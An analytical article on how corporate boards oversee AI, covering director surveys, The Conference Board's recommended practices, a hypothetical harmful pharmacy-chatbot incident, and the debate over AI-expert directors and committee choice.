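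Directors' interest in training is also limited. Almost one-third of directors in an earlier PwC survey said they had sought education on AI, according to CIO Dive. That is more than the 18% of NACD's respondents whose board had a plan for such education, probably in part because directors can take a course without waiting for the board to organise one.

NACD's most useful results concern what boards do after they put AI on the agenda. While 62% had set aside time for the full board to discuss it, only 27% had written AI oversight into committee charters and 23% had audited where the company used AI. Just 6%, or nine of the 146 respondents, had set metrics for management's reports. The margin of error on the 62% figure is about 8 points, far too small to explain these differences. Because the same people answered about all four activities, comparing them is also more reliable than comparing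 NACD's results with The Conference Board's survey.

Without agreed metrics, managers largely decide what the board hears about AI. More generally, 82% of the directors PwC surveyed said board materials could be better, and 32% of the 524 executives said management could be more open about key risks or internal challenges.

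## What The Conference Board advises directors to do

The Conference Board advises directors to decide who on the board oversees AI, agree with management on what it must report, and learn enough to question those reports. *Top 5 Corporate Governance Priorities for 2026* (Tonello, Gwin and Jones, 2026), which The Conference Board produced with ESGAUGE and the search firm Heidrick & Struggles, gives the fullest public version of this advice. It lists formal AI governance as the fourth of five priorities because many boards now set aside time for AI but most have not yet made it part of their formal structure.

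Much of the report describes what "leading boards" do. It doesn't name these boards, count them or explain what makes them leading, so these descriptions are better read as recommendations than as findings about common practice. Jones and Steve Odland, The Conference Board's president and chief executive, add detail in its May 2026 podcast.

### The recommended practices

Six practices recur in this advice. The Conference Board rarely says which failure each practice should prevent, so the last column gives the most likely one.

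| Practice | Who acts | What reaches the board | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign AI oversight | The full board | Regular reports to a named committee or to all directors | Each committee assumes another is watching |
| Fit committees to the company's risks | The full board | Reports on AI alongside the risks it affects | A new committee duplicates an old one, or an overloaded one neglects AI |
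| Set escalation rules | Management drafts them and the board questions them | Serious incidents, between meetings if necessary | Bad news stops with the team that caused it |
| Rate AI in the risk inventory | Management | The rating and any change in it | Nobody tracks the risk |
| Run a cross-functional group | Executives from technology, legal, HR and the business units | One account of AI across the company | Each department sees only its own part |
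| Educate every director | Management and outside experts | Briefings and an independent check on them | Directors can't tell a good answer from a bad one |

Boards that assign AI to a committee rarely create a new one for it. Tonello and colleagues favour adding AI to the board's existing risk, audit or strategy discussions and making clear which committees or directors are responsible. In a survey by the consulting firm Pearl Meyer, directors cared more than executives about AI having a clear owner (Fortune, 2026). Peter Thies, who co-wrote the survey report, said executives worry less about ownership because so many of them are involved with AI. But without a clear owner, directors could hear from legal, HR and IT and still not know who approved a particular system.

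Tonello and colleagues want management to define what counts as an AI incident, how staff escalate problems and how the company tests its response. They also recommend scenario exercises, which boards once reserved for cyberattacks and financial stress, though few boards take part in them. The report does not define an incident. If a company counts only outages and data leaks, its board may never learn that an AI system confidently gave a customer a wrong answer.

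Many AI risks, such as bias, data governance and regulatory exposure, extend risks that companies already manage. Tonello and colleagues therefore advise using existing controls and looking for what AI changes, for instance when a system makes more decisions on its own. Jones warns in the podcast against an "endless laundry list" of AI risks on the heat map, and wants companies to pick out the most material ones. But a single rating for "AI" would be too broad, because it would lump a harmless writing tool together with a system that decides who gets a loan.

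The October 2025 report on risk disclosures gives less procedural advice. According to its summary on the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance (2025), growing cyber threats are leading boards to expect AI-specific controls and testing, and oversight of vendors. The summary also recommends that directors combine legal, operational and reputational oversight, which makes sense because one bad system can cause all three kinds of problem.

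The management group needs to know which systems the company is building or buying, what data each one uses, what its risks are and who approves it. Jones says that whoever chairs the group ultimately answers to the board. Odland adds that this person must have the standing and authority to work across the company.

The Conference Board's *The Governance of AI* (2023), the agenda for the June 2023 members' briefing, lists questions about which cross-functional structures might help, what education directors need, what they should ask management, whether AI affects the board's structure and composition, and what the chief legal officer should do. More than two years later, *Navigating the Future of AI* (2025), a series of Conference Board member roundtables, again covered cross-functional oversight and the division of work between board and management. Neither document answers the questions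 it raises, and the repetition suggests that members had not settled the matter.

Odland says in the podcast that the whole board must reach some level of understanding and govern AI together. NACD's *Director Essentials* likewise recommends that directors learn about technology together and continuously. Odland wants management to teach directors what the company is doing, and outside experts to confirm it and point out what management has missed.

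Directors may not feel they need the lessons. In *Survey Highlights Growing Disconnect Between CEOs & Boards on AI*, Morrison (2026) reports that 75% of directors surveyed by the consulting firm BCG thought their understanding of AI matched or exceeded that of their peers, while 35% of chief executives agreed that boards overestimate their own understanding. BCG recommends that chief executives educate their boards personally. This would be convenient, but it would make directors even more dependent on the chief executive, the person they most need to question.

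### Protecting what the company knows

The Conference Board gave boards more specific tasks in a members' briefing on 17 April 2024, "Board Oversight of Knowledge Protection in the Era of AI". The briefing addressed the risk that an employee could give valuable company knowledge to an AI tool with a single click. According to the agenda, boards had taken a fragmented and rather technical approach that concentrated on data security and privacy. The agenda also said that only 45% of directors felt well prepared for a cybersecurity crisis, and cited a finding that 63% of directors and 73% of chief legal officers believed AI would increase their company's risk.

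The agenda lists four tasks for the board:

- understand the scope of the company's knowledge, which sits with its workforce as well as in databases and intellectual property;
- keep up with changing threats to it;
- oversee its protection;
- balance protecting it against using it in the company's strategy.

The fourth task is the hardest because banning outside AI tools would keep a company's formulas and customer records safer, but staff would lose the benefit of the tools, and some would probably use them anyway on their own accounts. The board can ask management which kinds of information staff may never enter and how the company would find out if they did. It doesn't need to approve each tool. The briefing was also due to cover whether boards needed to change their composition, structure or processes to carry out these tasks.

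### A chatbot that gives harmful answers

Jones asks in the podcast whether the product team is responsible for a chatbot that deals with customers. The answer matters most when something goes wrong, for example if a pharmacy chain buys a chatbot to handle orders and it tells some customers that they can safely combine two medicines that are dangerous together.

Customer service staff notice the complaints first. If the company's rules count a dangerous answer as an incident, the staff report it immediately to the cross-functional management group. The group switches off all answers about medicines, warns the customers affected and asks the supplier for its records. It also finds out who approved the launch and what tests the company ran. Because customers could be injured, the rules require the group's chair to tell the chair of the responsible committee, perhaps within a day. Tonello and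 colleagues suggest no time limit, so each company would have to set its own.

If the audit committee is responsible, it leaves the chatbot's repair to management and asks when the first complaint arrived, how long it took to reach the management group, and whether other tools use the same model. It may hire an outside specialist to test the repaired system, since the managers who bought it have an interest in declaring the problem solved. It also reviews the risk inventory. If management rated the chatbot as low risk because it was only supposed to take orders, other systems may be underrated for the same reason.

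The committee's chair then takes the case to the full board, which has to decide whether the company should offer automated answers about medicines and, if so, how much human review to require. The directors record the discussion in the minutes and set a date for management to report back. Without escalation rules, they might have learned of the problem at the next quarterly meeting or from a newspaper.

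### Whether the board needs an AI expert

The D&O Diary's *AI and Corporate Governance* (2026), a post on a blog about directors' liability, notes that some commentators want boards to recruit a specialist. The case for one is that a board without technical knowledge can't effectively question management. The Next Web's *Most CEOs think their boards are rushing AI* points out that boards meet only a handful of times a year, rely on management's presentations and consist largely of people with expertise in other fields. Tonello and colleagues cite a 2024 Heidrick & Struggles survey in which fewer than 40% of AI and data leaders thought their board understood AI well enough to oversee it effectively. A specialist might notice, for example, that a presentation gives a system's average error rate but not its error rate in cases where a mistake could hurt someone.

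In *Board Oversight of AI*, Gesser, Juergens and colleagues (2026), lawyers at Debevoise & Plimpton, are more cautious. They argue that few people combine deep knowledge of AI with the qualities of a good public company director, and that very few companies depend on AI so heavily that they need such a director. They also worry that other directors would defer to the specialist and lose some of their incentive to learn. Many candidates would have investments in AI companies or ties to vendors, which the board would have to manage. Even so, the lawyers would not discourage a board that finds a suitable candidate.

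They also point out that Delaware law protects directors who rely in good faith on officers and carefully chosen experts, so a board can get much of its technical knowledge from outside. This is a defence against claims of carelessness, however, and wouldn't help directors who ignored what the experts told them.

Two practical problems strengthen the lawyers' case. Jones says directors need continuous training because they face a new set of issues and models every three to six months. At that pace, a specialist's knowledge would also soon be out of date unless the specialist kept working with the technology. In addition, the average S&P 500 board fills only about one seat a year, so recruiting an AI specialist could take that year's only opening.

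The Conference Board agrees more with the lawyers than with those who want a specialist director. Odland says in the podcast that boards once brought in one expert for each subject, such as cybersecurity or mergers, and that this model "really fell apart". Tonello and colleagues warn that such "balkanized" boards can struggle when something unforeseen happens. They prefer directors with broad operating experience, supported by outside advisers on technical questions. Neither source gives an example of a board that failed in this way.

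This position fits poorly with The Conference Board's April 2026 press release, which presents the scarcity of directors with AI expertise as a gap in preparedness. If the aim is for every director to understand AI reasonably well, the number of declared experts is a poor measure of progress, and the executives' ratings of board fluency are a better one.

The fear that other directors will defer to an AI specialist is probably overstated. US rules already require companies to disclose whether their audit committee has a financial expert, and the other members still have to oversee the accounts. The scarcity of specialists is a stronger objection. A company that sells AI products or uses AI for its central decisions could well justify giving a specialist a seat. A retailer that buys ordinary tools would get most of the benefit from an adviser chosen by the board.

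### Audit committee or technology committee

An audit committee already oversees financial controls and often cybersecurity, so it can take on AI without much reorganisation. Even where the full board or a technology committee leads, PwC would leave the audit committee in charge of how AI fits into enterprise risk management and how AI models are governed. The main drawback is time, since EY describes audit committees' workload as increasingly heavy. A committee that spends most of its meetings on risks may also pay too little attention to whether the company is investing in the right AI projects.

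A technology committee can give such questions more time. Morrison links the shift towards these committees to a broader view of AI as a matter of strategy as well as risk. But a small board would have one more committee to fill. The committee's members may also become attached to projects they have followed from the start and be slow to recommend stopping one.

The Conference Board doesn't recommend one committee to oversee AI for every company. Jones says in the podcast that no single arrangement dominates. The March report favours existing structures, which would usually mean the audit or risk committee, unless the board already has a technology committee. Gesser and colleagues also leave the choice to each company. For a company that mainly buys AI to run its operations, the audit committee is probably enough, provided the full board discusses strategy. If AI is changing the company's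 product, a technology committee could oversee the investment while the audit committee continues to oversee the controls. The two charters would then need to state which committee is told about an incident first.

### Evidence that the advice works

The Conference Board offers no evidence in its public material that any of these practices reduces harm or improves results. Neither the March report nor the podcast compares companies that follow the advice with companies that don't.

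The nearest outside evidence is the global survey by Protiviti and BoardProspects. The trade site TechIntelPro's headline on the survey links how often boards discuss AI to a gap in returns. Frequent discussion may help, but managers also like to present projects that are going well, and a company that has invested heavily in AI is likely to discuss it more whatever the result. Protiviti also sells advice on the subject. A link with financial returns wouldn't establish whether board attention prevents harmful errors like the pharmacy chatbot's.

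A better test would follow similar companies over several years and compare how many serious AI incidents each had, how quickly the board heard of them and what they cost. Companies seldom publish such records. The raw numbers could also mislead, because a company that adopted good escalation rules would at first record more incidents as fewer went unreported.
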